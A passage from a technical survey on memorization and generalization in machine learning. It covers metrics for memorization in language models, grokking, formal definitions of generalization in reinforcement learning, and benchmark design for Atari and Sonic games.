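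$$\text{mem}_U(x)\approx -\log_2 p_{\theta}(x)+\log_2 \max\{p_{\theta}(x),\,p_{\hat\theta}(x)\}$$

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has memorized 30 bits. If the trained model needs 120 bits, the measured memorization is zero. Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorization, to distinguish it from what a model should learn. Their example is a training text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A reference model that can do the arithmetic already compresses the answer well, so most of the answer counts as generalization.

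"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) estimated the total capacity of a model by training it on random tokens, which have no pattern to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the data set grew, the amount of information the model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

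The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. If the rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. With that capacity, it could not have stored most of its training data word for word, but it would have room for thousands of books.

They then trained models on real web text, after carefully removing duplicates. With enough data, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so generalization explained all the successful extraction. The GPT-Neo result came from text with many duplicates, so the two findings are compatible.

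The bit count depends heavily on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on a bigger data set that included the same passages. Anything the reference model has memorized counts as general knowledge, which makes the estimate of memorization too low.

Image generators also memorize less when they are trained on more data. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, counts a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image is below a threshold. Larger networks needed more training data before the share of memorized images fell.

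### A correction for common text

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that allows for common phrases without any retraining. They start from Bayes' rule for a prompt p and the text s that follows it:

$$P(s\mid p)=P(s)\cdot\frac{P(p\mid s)}{P(p)}$$

The left side is what extraction tests measure. It can be high because s is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because s is tied to this particular prompt, which makes the fraction large. Only the tie to the prompt should count as memorization. Their procedure is as follows:

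1. Take a passage from the training data and split it into p and s. Multiply the model's probabilities for the tokens of s to get P(s | p).
2. Drop the passage if P(s | p) is below a threshold m, since the model is unlikely to recite it anyway. They set m to 0.01 when s has 4 tokens and 0.0001 when it has 50.
3. Draw 5,000 other prompts at random from the training data and calculate the probability of s after each. The average is an estimate of P(s).
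4. Divide P(s | p) by P(s). The passage counts as memorized if the ratio is above a second threshold, n, which is the average ratio for a list of stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

Suppose two endings each have a probability of 0.3 after their own prompts. If the first has an average probability of 0.1 after random prompts, its ratio is 3. If the second has an average of 0.0001, its ratio is 3,000, so the prompt matters far more for the second ending.

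Tiwari and colleagues compared the ratio with counterfactual memorization on 50 passages from Wikipedia, retraining a small model without each passage in turn, and found a correlation of 0.71. They then applied the full test to Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that an extraction test would label memorized failed the new test. Failures were most common when s was a four-token name, often that of a famous person or place. Even among 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed.

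The three tests for text can give quite different results. These are the ones to expect for four kinds of training text, assuming that the model completes all of them correctly:

| Training text | Extractable | Counterfactual score | Prior-aware ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number printed on one page | Yes | High | High |
| A sentence ending in "the United States of America" | Yes | Near zero | Low |
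| A software licence copied into thousands of files | Yes | Near zero | High |
| A multiplication that the model can work out | Yes | Near zero | High |

The last row shows a weakness of the new test. The answer to a multiplication problem is rare after random prompts but can be calculated from its own prompt, so the ratio misclassifies calculation as memorization. The correction works for common text but not for rare text that is predictable from its prompt.

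The threshold n is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average over stock phrases, so some of those phrases may fall above it. Tiwari and colleagues found that moderate changes to n made little difference to their counts, but the counts for 50-token endings were very small, between 4 and 29 passages. They have tested the method only on base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. The 55–90% range is good evidence that extraction tests overcount, but only a rough estimate of how much.

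### Rewording the question

All these tests assume that the tester knows what was in the training data. For many code-writing models, nobody outside the developer does. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, look instead at how quickly performance falls when they change a question in ways that shouldn't matter. They define the memorization advantage as

$$ma(M,x,y)=|p_\theta(y\mid x)-p_\theta(y\mid x'(x))|$$

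where x is a question from the training data, y is its answer and x′ is a similar question that the model has not seen. Since they don't know the training data, what they actually measure is sensitivity. They make five increasingly altered versions of each question, by paraphrasing English instructions or giving variables random names. They collect several answers to each version and record the largest drop in performance from one version to the next.

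They tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. This looks like memorization, and StarCoder's training data did include APPS. But the training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder didn't stand out in the same way there, so the test seems to have missed that case.

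Two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data had low sensitivity: 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, and below 0.1 for CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from them. But they concede that a model trained on many copies of a problem may also tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything more general. A model that gives the same answer to every question would also have a sensitivity of zero. High scores are just as ambiguous, because a model that barely understands a problem may fail when the wording changes. Sensitivity is useful for finding suspicious cases, but it can't show that a benchmark wasn't memorized.

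### Why rare cases need memorizing

Feldman argues that the most accurate models need to memorize. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, which differ in species, viewing angle and surroundings. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so many of the rare ones appear exactly once in a training set.

If the label of such an example can't be inferred from the rest of the data, a model can only get it right by memorizing it. Memorizing helps with new members of the subgroup if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, but it is useless if the example is an outlier that will never recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorize all such examples, including the useless ones.

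In the simplest version of Feldman's model, where every label is correct, this gives a lower limit on the expected error:

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{best possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong})$$

The added error per example, τ₁, depends on how common the rare subgroups are. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common subgroup's frequency is proportional to 1/i. In this case, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a model that doesn't memorize the one-offs has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

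Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on real images. Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with memorization scores of at least 0.3 reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorized examples contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones.

They then searched for pairs in which a memorized training image raised the accuracy on one particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, which involved 888 of its 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. As the theory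 predicts, memorizing these training images helped almost only on a few similar test images.

Part of the effect comes from flaws in the data set. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series, which a well-made test set would not share with its training set. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these were similar images that did not come from the same series. MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary much less, had only 35 pairs.

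The argument assumes that most labels are correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the proofs extend to typical data sets. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that memorization and generalization are not opposites, since memorizing one case can let a model answer a similar new question correctly.

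### Grokking

A network can also memorize its training data first and generalize much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking*, using small tables of arithmetic. In their best-known example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn the structure only from the equations. The training set contained half of all the equations.

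The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on the held-out equations approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late generalization grokking. The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On a related task with 25–30% of the equations in the training set, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, the delay was small. For some operations, the network never generalized.

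In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network adds numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles using trigonometric identities, and picks the answer whose angle matches the sum. It does this at five frequencies. Removing those five reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is convincing evidence that the network uses a general method and not a stored table.

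Knowing the method allowed them to follow its development during training, which had three phases:

1. The network memorizes the training equations.
2. The general method gradually forms, while accuracy on held-out equations stays low.
3. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the memorized solution, and held-out accuracy jumps.

The sudden jump therefore comes at the end of a gradual process. In one explanation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits to Varma and colleagues, the general method needs smaller weights than the memorized table to produce the same answers, so weight decay eventually favours it. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing if training continues on too little data.

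Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss. A network with large weights can fit its training data long before its weights reach the size that works on new data. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, so it doesn't require a neural network.

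The order in which models memorize and generalize varies. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorized until the data exceeded their capacity and only then began to generalize. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) found the reverse order in small transformers trained on an invented grammar. Encoding a six-word sentence took 35.44 bits with uniform guessing and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar, so any saving beyond the 14.51-bit difference had to come from memorizing particular sentences.

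Early in training, the savings on training sentences and held-out sentences grew together towards 14.51 bits. Later, the larger models exceeded that figure on the training sentences and got worse on the held-out ones. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues compared data sets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed single models over time. Wang and colleagues' larger models generalized best early on, whereas Power and colleagues' network needed about a million steps to generalize, so a test at a single point in training can badly overstate or understate how well a model generalizes at other points.

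## A formal definition of generalization for reinforcement learning

Researchers test whether an image classifier generalizes by showing it new photos, but they usually test a game-playing agent or a robot on new levels, such as another maze, a heavier load to carry, or the same platform game with its pits in different places. A single Markov decision process (MDP) does not distinguish training levels from held-out ones, so researchers extended the formalism to do so.

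### Many levels as one object

In a very small example game, the agent stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit at one end, which is equally likely to be the left or the right. A sign shows which end has the exit. Each level also has its own wallpaper, which is unrelated to the exit's position. The agent picks a direction and the episode ends, with a reward of 1 for finding the exit and 0 otherwise.

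Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a way to treat such a collection as one object, the contextual Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of contexts C, which are the levels, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context c:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, R_c, T_c, p_c)$$

The levels share their states S and actions A, but the rewards, transitions and starting states can depend on the context c, which is chosen at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. Hallak and colleagues had websites in mind. A visitor's age, location and device stay the same during a visit and affect how the visitor behaves, but they are often unknown and have to be inferred from clicks. The goal was to lose as little reward as possible compared with a website that is always given its visitor's type. The website kept learning throughout, so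 there were no separate training and test visitors.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) adds the train-test split and makes the context part of the state. A full state is then a pair (c, s′), where c stays fixed during the episode and s′ can change. In the corridor, c covers the wallpaper, the sign and the side of the exit, and s′ is the agent's position. Hallak and colleagues had argued against merging context and state, since the result is one large MDP made of pieces with no path between them. That structure is accurate for studying generalization, because a new level is a piece that the agent has never visited.

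Kirk and colleagues build on the merged version in their survey and write the CMDP as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c))$$

Here p(c) is the probability of each level and p(s′ | c) is the probability of each starting state within it. The function φ maps the full state to an observation in the set O, so it determines how much of the level the agent can see. In the corridor, the agent sees the wallpaper and the sign but not the exit. The transition function T must assign zero probability to any change of level during an episode.

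Researchers have some choice in what counts as a level. If a game has random events, such as dice rolls, they can treat it as a single random environment, or fix the random seed and treat each seed as its own deterministic level. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song point out that an agent can therefore memorize in two ways. It might learn the dice rolls of a few seeds and fail on all others, or it might handle any dice rolls in one game but fail in similar games. Kirk and colleagues treat these events as random and don't count their seeds as levels, because nobody controls random events in the real world.

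### Zero-shot policy transfer

A researcher can now choose a set of training levels, C_train, and a set of test levels, C_test. For any set of levels C′, the expected return of a policy π is its average over the levels in that set:

$$J(\pi, C') = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid c \in C')}\left[\text{return of } \pi \text{ on level } c\right]$$

The levels in C′ keep their relative probabilities. If C′ contains only three levels, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in the full collection, they make up 25%, 25% and 50% of the training episodes.

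Kirk and colleagues define a zero-shot policy transfer problem as a CMDP with a choice of C_train and C_test. The agent may train only on C_train, for a limited number of steps and episodes, and the objective is to maximize J(π, C_test). In the standard protocol for the Procgen games, for example, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 generated levels and is then tested on the full distribution of levels. In one variant, the training algorithm may also choose which training levels to practise more often.

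This definition allows the test levels to include training levels. Suppose a game has only 1,000 equally likely levels, and an agent trains on 200 of them and is tested on all 1,000. If it scores 1.0 on the levels it has memorized and 0.5 on the rest, its test return is 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 it gets on new levels. The overlap has a negligible effect when there are vastly more possible levels than training levels. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) avoids the issue by requiring that the training and test sets have no levels in common.

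The training and evaluation levels may also come from different distributions. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same framework in this way, with levels that vary in physical properties such as gravity or friction. If each property is a number, a test can use values inside the training range (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation).

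"Zero-shot" rules out further training on the test levels, but it doesn't require the agent to behave the same way throughout an episode. The policy may use everything it has observed since the episode began. Ndir and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot in worlds with different gravity or friction. In a few-shot test, the robot could explore a new world, update its policy and try again. In a zero-shot test, it has one try with a fixed policy. Their method adapts within that try as follows:

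1. The robot takes its first action with no information about the hidden property.
2. After every step, it adds the transition (the old state, the action and the new state) to a list.
3. A trained network, the context encoder, summarizes the list as a few numbers.
4. The policy network receives these numbers along with the current state and picks the next action.

The parameters of both networks stay fixed during the test, so the robot adjusts its gait without learning anything that lasts into the next episode. The objective includes only the return within single episodes, so adaptation across episodes can't contribute to it. The definition therefore also leaves out how quickly an agent could learn a new game, which is central to François Chollet's definition of intelligence.

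Some researchers use "zero-shot RL" for a different problem, in which the task changes but the environment may stay the same. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for algorithms that explore an environment and can then produce a good policy for any reward function.

### The gap between training and test return

The generalization gap carries over from supervised learning with its sign reversed, because a high return is good and a high loss is bad:

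$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

An agent in the corridor could follow any of three policies. The first has memorized which way to go for each training level's wallpaper and guesses when the wallpaper is new. The second reads the sign but misreads it 10% of the time. The third picks a direction at random.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
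|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes the wallpaper | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reads the sign imperfectly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Training return ranks the memorizing policy first, although that policy is no better than chance on new levels. The random policy has a gap of zero, like the coin flip among the photo classifiers, so the gap can't separate it from the policy that reads the sign. Test return identifies the best policy, so it should take priority. The gap is still useful because the memorizing and random policies have the same test return, and the gap shows that the memorizing policy learned something that didn't transfer, whereas the random policy learned nothing.

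The size of the gap also depends on whether rewards are comparable between the training and test levels. If the exits in the test levels were worth 2 points instead of 1, the memorizing policy would average 1.0 in both training and testing. Its gap would be zero, even though it would still miss half of the test exits.

Kirk and colleagues still consider the gap useful when the benchmark differs from the environment where the agent will be deployed. Suppose algorithm A has a test return of 0.80 and a gap of 0.15, while algorithm B has a test return of 0.78 and a gap of 0.02. A cautious user might prefer B because its return seems less likely to fall far below its training return. That is a reasonable guess, but a small gap on one set of test levels doesn't guarantee a small gap elsewhere.

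### Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one

Maximizing performance on the training cases usually works in supervised learning. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue that it can be the wrong goal in reinforcement learning, even when the training and test levels come from the same source.

They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of every habitat, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a picture of a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otter enclosure. With enough training, the robot learns to read the maps of all the training zoos perfectly, so map reading succeeds 100% of the time there and becomes its policy. If it can read only 80% of new maps, peeking would work better in new zoos. The robot can't learn this from its training return, because peeking is the worse strategy in every training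 zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a related problem in a guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. Each episode shows the agent one picture. A wrong guess costs 1 point and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, while a right guess costs nothing and ends the episode. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They compared it with two modified agents:

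- One makes the same first guess but guesses at random if that is wrong.
- The other works by elimination, trying its most likely label first, then the next most likely, and so on.

All three did equally well on the training pictures. On test pictures, the plain DQN agent did worse than the other two, because it repeated the same wrong guess at every step.

Rare mistakes can still lower the return a lot. Suppose the agents' first guess is right for 90% of new pictures and an episode ends after 20 guesses. The plain agent loses 20 points on one picture in ten, for an average return of −2. The agent that switches to random guesses averages about −0.88. The agent that eliminates wrong answers makes at most nine wrong guesses, so its average is between −0.9 and −0.1. All three would score 90% accuracy on an ordinary image classification test.

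Giving the agent a memory isn't enough to fix this. Once it labels every training picture correctly on the first attempt, training doesn't teach it what to do after a mistake, because knowing this would earn it no extra reward. Ghosh (2021) describes the same problem with mazes in a blog post about the research. An agent that sees a whole maze from above can learn the shortest path through every training maze. If it walks into a wall in a new maze, it may keep walking into that wall, because it hasn't learned to choose differently after a failed move.

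Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem with what they call the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, one in which the agent can't see the full state, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with a prior P(M), which gives a probability to every way the environment might work.
2. Update it on the training data D. The result, P(M | D), covers the environments that are consistent with everything seen in training.
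3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment M from P(M | D).
4. Let the agent play the episode in M without telling it which M it is in.

In the guessing game, each M is a labelling of all possible pictures that agrees with the training labels. The agent can see the picture, so it knows which level it is in, but it doesn't know which guess will end the episode. Suppose that under the labellings that fit the training data, a new picture is a T-shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4. The best policy is to guess "T-shirt" and, if that is wrong, "coat", for an expected return of −0.4. With a limit of 20 guesses, always guessing "T-shirt" has an expected return of −8.

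They proved that a policy's expected test return equals its return in this POMDP:

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

The policy with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best one for new levels, given what the agent could have learned from the training levels. It may need memory, random choices or actions taken only to gather information, none of which a fully observed MDP requires.

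The theorem assumes that the true environment comes from the prior, but nobody knows the right prior for a set of video games. Ghosh also concedes that P(M | D) can't be computed exactly for most interesting problems. LEEP, the researchers' approximate method, trains an ensemble of policies and had better test performance than the standard algorithm PPO on four Procgen games.

How much this matters depends on the game. In the corridor, the first choice ends the episode, so the agent cannot recover from a mistake and can only read the sign as well as possible. A policy that was perfect in training can lose more reward the longer an episode continues after a mistake.

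### Test levels that the agent could have reached

In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading to it from a starting state used in training. A test that starts the agent halfway through a platform level it trained on therefore overlaps with training, even if the agent never started there before, because it could have walked to that point. If the test changes the background colour instead, the new states are unreachable, since no sequence of moves in training would have led to them.

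If a test starts in a reachable state, the agent can't leave the set of reachable states by acting, so a policy that is optimal from every reachable state is also optimal in the test. This is true even if the policy has memorized the right action for each state. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) remark in *Explore-Go* that "generalization" may not be the best word for this. A reachable test requires wide exploration in training, including of states that the best route never passes through. An agent normally has little reason to learn about those states, since they don't affect its training return.

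There is no such guarantee when a test episode starts in a state the agent could not have reached during training. A policy can be perfect in every reachable state and arbitrarily bad in the others, so to do well the agent has to generalize from reachable states to unreachable ones.

In their 2023 paper, Weltevrede and colleagues tested both cases in a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agents trained from 40 starts and then took two tests of 40 new starts each. The reachable test changed only the agent's position and direction, while the unreachable test also moved the doorways to a layout that never occurred in training. The researchers compared five exploration schedules, in which the share of random actions declined over periods of 50,000 to 500,000 steps, with 100 training runs for each.

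Agents that explored more had almost the same training return, but they chose the optimal action in more of the reachable states and did better in the reachable test. They also did better in the unreachable test, which the guarantee doesn't explain.

*Explore-Go* offers an explanation using a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, so an agent that rarely leaves those routes can learn "on this colour, go down", which is useless with a new colour. But paths also connect the tips of the arms, so an agent that wanders will see all four arms in every colour. The colour then no longer predicts the right move, and the agent is more likely to ignore it.

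To get this effect, Weltevrede and colleagues let a separate exploring agent take a random number of steps at the start of each episode. The main PPO agent took over from there and trained only on its own part of the episode. Across 100 training runs, it generalized to new background colours, while an ordinary PPO agent did not. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) also found, in a simple CMDP, that exploration gives an agent knowledge that helps in unseen environments. Exploration makes a shortcut less likely but can't rule it out, since an agent could still learn a rule that works in every reachable state and fails on a new colour.

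All these test levels may be in-distribution. The unreachable starts in *Explore-Go* come from the same source as the training starts, so a start can be unreachable without being out-of-distribution.

### When generalization is possible

The definition of a CMDP doesn't require the levels to have anything in common. If the corridor had no sign, and nothing else the agent could see indicated where the exit was, no policy could score more than 0.5 on average on new levels, however many levels it had trained on. Kirk and colleagues therefore think it is almost certainly impossible to prove any generalization guarantee from the CMDP structure alone, without an assumption about what the levels share.

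Irpan and Song propose one such condition for benchmarks, the principle of unchanged optimality, under which a single policy should be optimal on every training, validation and test level. Supervised learning usually satisfies this automatically, because a model can give each photo its own correct label. A reinforcement learning benchmark can easily violate it by accident. Suppose a benchmark varies gravity in a physics simulator, and the agent observes only the current positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The best action depends on gravity, which the agent can't determine from a single observation, so no policy that uses only the current observation can be optimal in both strong and weak gravity.

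Some policy still has the highest average return, and that may be enough if the aim is robustness. But a low test return may then reflect missing information rather than poor generalization. With few training levels, an agent may also score well by fitting those levels with a policy that is far from the best one for the full collection.

Benchmark designers can fix this by adding the gravity to the observation or by giving the policy a memory of recent steps, from which it can infer the gravity. Memory is only an approximate fix because, as Hallak and colleagues note about hidden contexts, the agent is certain to incur some loss in every episode until it works out which context it is in.

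Showing the agent the hidden property doesn't always help either. Ndir and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot whose body mass varied, and measured the area under the reward curve during training, where higher is better. Agents that were given the mass scored −20,673, compared with 57,552 for agents that had no information about it and 62,282 for agents that inferred it. On a pendulum of varying length, agents that were given the length did better, scoring −80,745 against −115,649 for agents that had no information about it. These scores measure how well the agents learned the training levels, not how well they generalized, but they show that training may not find a good policy even when one exists.

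Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, asked how hard such a policy can be to find. They measured how similar two levels are by the largest difference in reward for any action, ξ_r, and the largest difference in transition probabilities, ξ_tr. For episodes of H steps with a total reward of at most 1, a classical result called the simulation lemma limits how much any policy's expected return can differ between the two levels:

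$$\left|J_{M_1}(\pi) - J_{M_2}(\pi)\right| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

If the levels have identical transitions, rewards that differ by at most 0.0001 and episodes of 100 steps, their returns differ by at most 0.01. An agent can then train on one level and do almost equally well on the others. If the rewards differ by up to 0.01, the limit on the difference in returns is 1, which allows any difference at all.

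For this second case, Malik and colleagues constructed a collection of levels with identical, deterministic transitions and reward differences on the order of 1/H. Each level is quick to solve by itself, and one policy is optimal from the start of all of them, but they proved that finding a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best linear policy's can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with H. The levels are trees of choices, and the small differences in reward hide the one path that does well on every level. With two actions and 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁵.

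They also found that generalization is feasible when one policy is close to optimal from every state of every level, not only from the start, and the levels share deterministic transitions. Their algorithm builds a plan one step at a time. At each step, it tries every action in many sampled levels, estimates the best return still available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average estimate. With two actions, 50 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 2 million sampled levels per step, which is a lot but far fewer than 10¹⁵.

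The finished plan is a fixed sequence of actions, like the memorized button presses that fail when a pit moves. It works here because all the levels share the same transitions. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting, several steps removed from practice. Their negative result also concerns the worst case, and designers of real games don't deliberately hide good policies. But it shows that generalizing across levels can be hard even when they look alike and share an optimal policy.

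### A class of problems with no single measure

Kirk and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalization is a class of problems, each with its own CMDP, training levels and test levels. In medicine, each patient could be a level, with a different response to treatment and a partly known history. A robot could be trained on simulated levels and tested on real ones. For a self-driving car, the level could include the destination, which the car is given, and the condition of the road surface, which it may have to estimate.

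Getting better at one of these problems can make an agent worse at another. An agent that learns to ignore wallpaper does well in the corridor with the sign, but it has to guess in a corridor that has no sign and where blue wallpaper always means "left". Its average score over both kinds of corridor would depend mostly on how many of each the tester included. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any single general measure of progress exists, and they recommend comparing test returns on benchmarks for specific difficulties, such as distracting visuals, random dynamics or rare rewards.

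## Training on some generated levels and testing on others

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the main benchmark of deep reinforcement learning in the 2010s, lets an agent play dozens of Atari 2600 console games from the screen image. The console had no source of randomness, so almost every game starts the same way each time and responds the same way to the same button presses. An agent can therefore score well by storing one good sequence of presses.

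Researchers first responded by adding noise to the games. Later, they held back whole levels for testing and found that this required far more training levels than most video games contain.

### Adding noise to Atari games

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried and the rewards that followed, and replays the best sequence, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

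Their remedy was sticky actions. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new action a with probability ς and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

With ς = 0.25, the value they used, the chance that ten changes of button in a row all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A stored sequence soon gets out of step with the game. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay, as the scores after 50 million frames show:

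| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute beat the DQN neural network in two of the five games, but with sticky actions it lost badly in all five.

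Other researchers had varied the start of the game instead, by making the agent wait a random number of frames or take over from a human player partway through. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones adds noise throughout the game, but in a game like Q\*bert one wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. Sticky actions became a common default, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, turns them on automatically. In the experiments reported with the framework, sticky actions usually lowered scores but didn't change the ranking of the two methods compared.

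Sticky actions test whether an agent responds to the screen, but not whether it could play another level. If a jump comes a few frames late, the pit is still in the same place. An agent that trains with sticky actions will meet the same small deviations many times and can memorize a response to each. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) calls the remedy superficial because the agent keeps encountering nearly identical states.

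*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) had already reported evidence for this in small grid mazes, where agents collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on others. The best agents reached the maximum training reward in every case, but those trained on only 10 mazes did badly on new ones.

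They then adapted the random-label experiment to agents. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of up to one half and kept the result fixed for that maze. When the probability is one half, an object's type doesn't predict its reward, so an agent can only do well by memorizing individual mazes. With small training sets, agents still got close to the maximum reward. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they did much better than an untrained agent.

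Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions and random starting positions to these mazes, both to prevent overfitting during training and to detect it afterwards. Neither method reliably prevented or detected overfitting, and only testing on held-out mazes consistently revealed it.

### Holding back Sonic levels

Commercial games already have separate levels that can be divided into training and test sets. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) held out 11 of 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games for testing. They chose test levels from zones that also had training levels, so the layouts were new but most of the objects and textures were familiar.

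An agent could practise on each test level for 1 million steps, about 18.5 hours of game time, so this was not a zero-shot test. The agent's score was the average over all the episodes in that period. Reaching the end of a level was worth 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. Human players got two hours on the training levels and then one hour on each test level.

| Player | Average test score |
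|---|---|
| Humans | 7,438 |
| PPO, first trained on the training levels | 3,128 |
| Rainbow (a DQN variant), first trained on the training levels | 2,969 |
| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 |
| JERK | 1,904 |
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 |

Training on other levels doubled PPO's score, so something useful did transfer. For Rainbow, the gain was small compared with the variation between runs.

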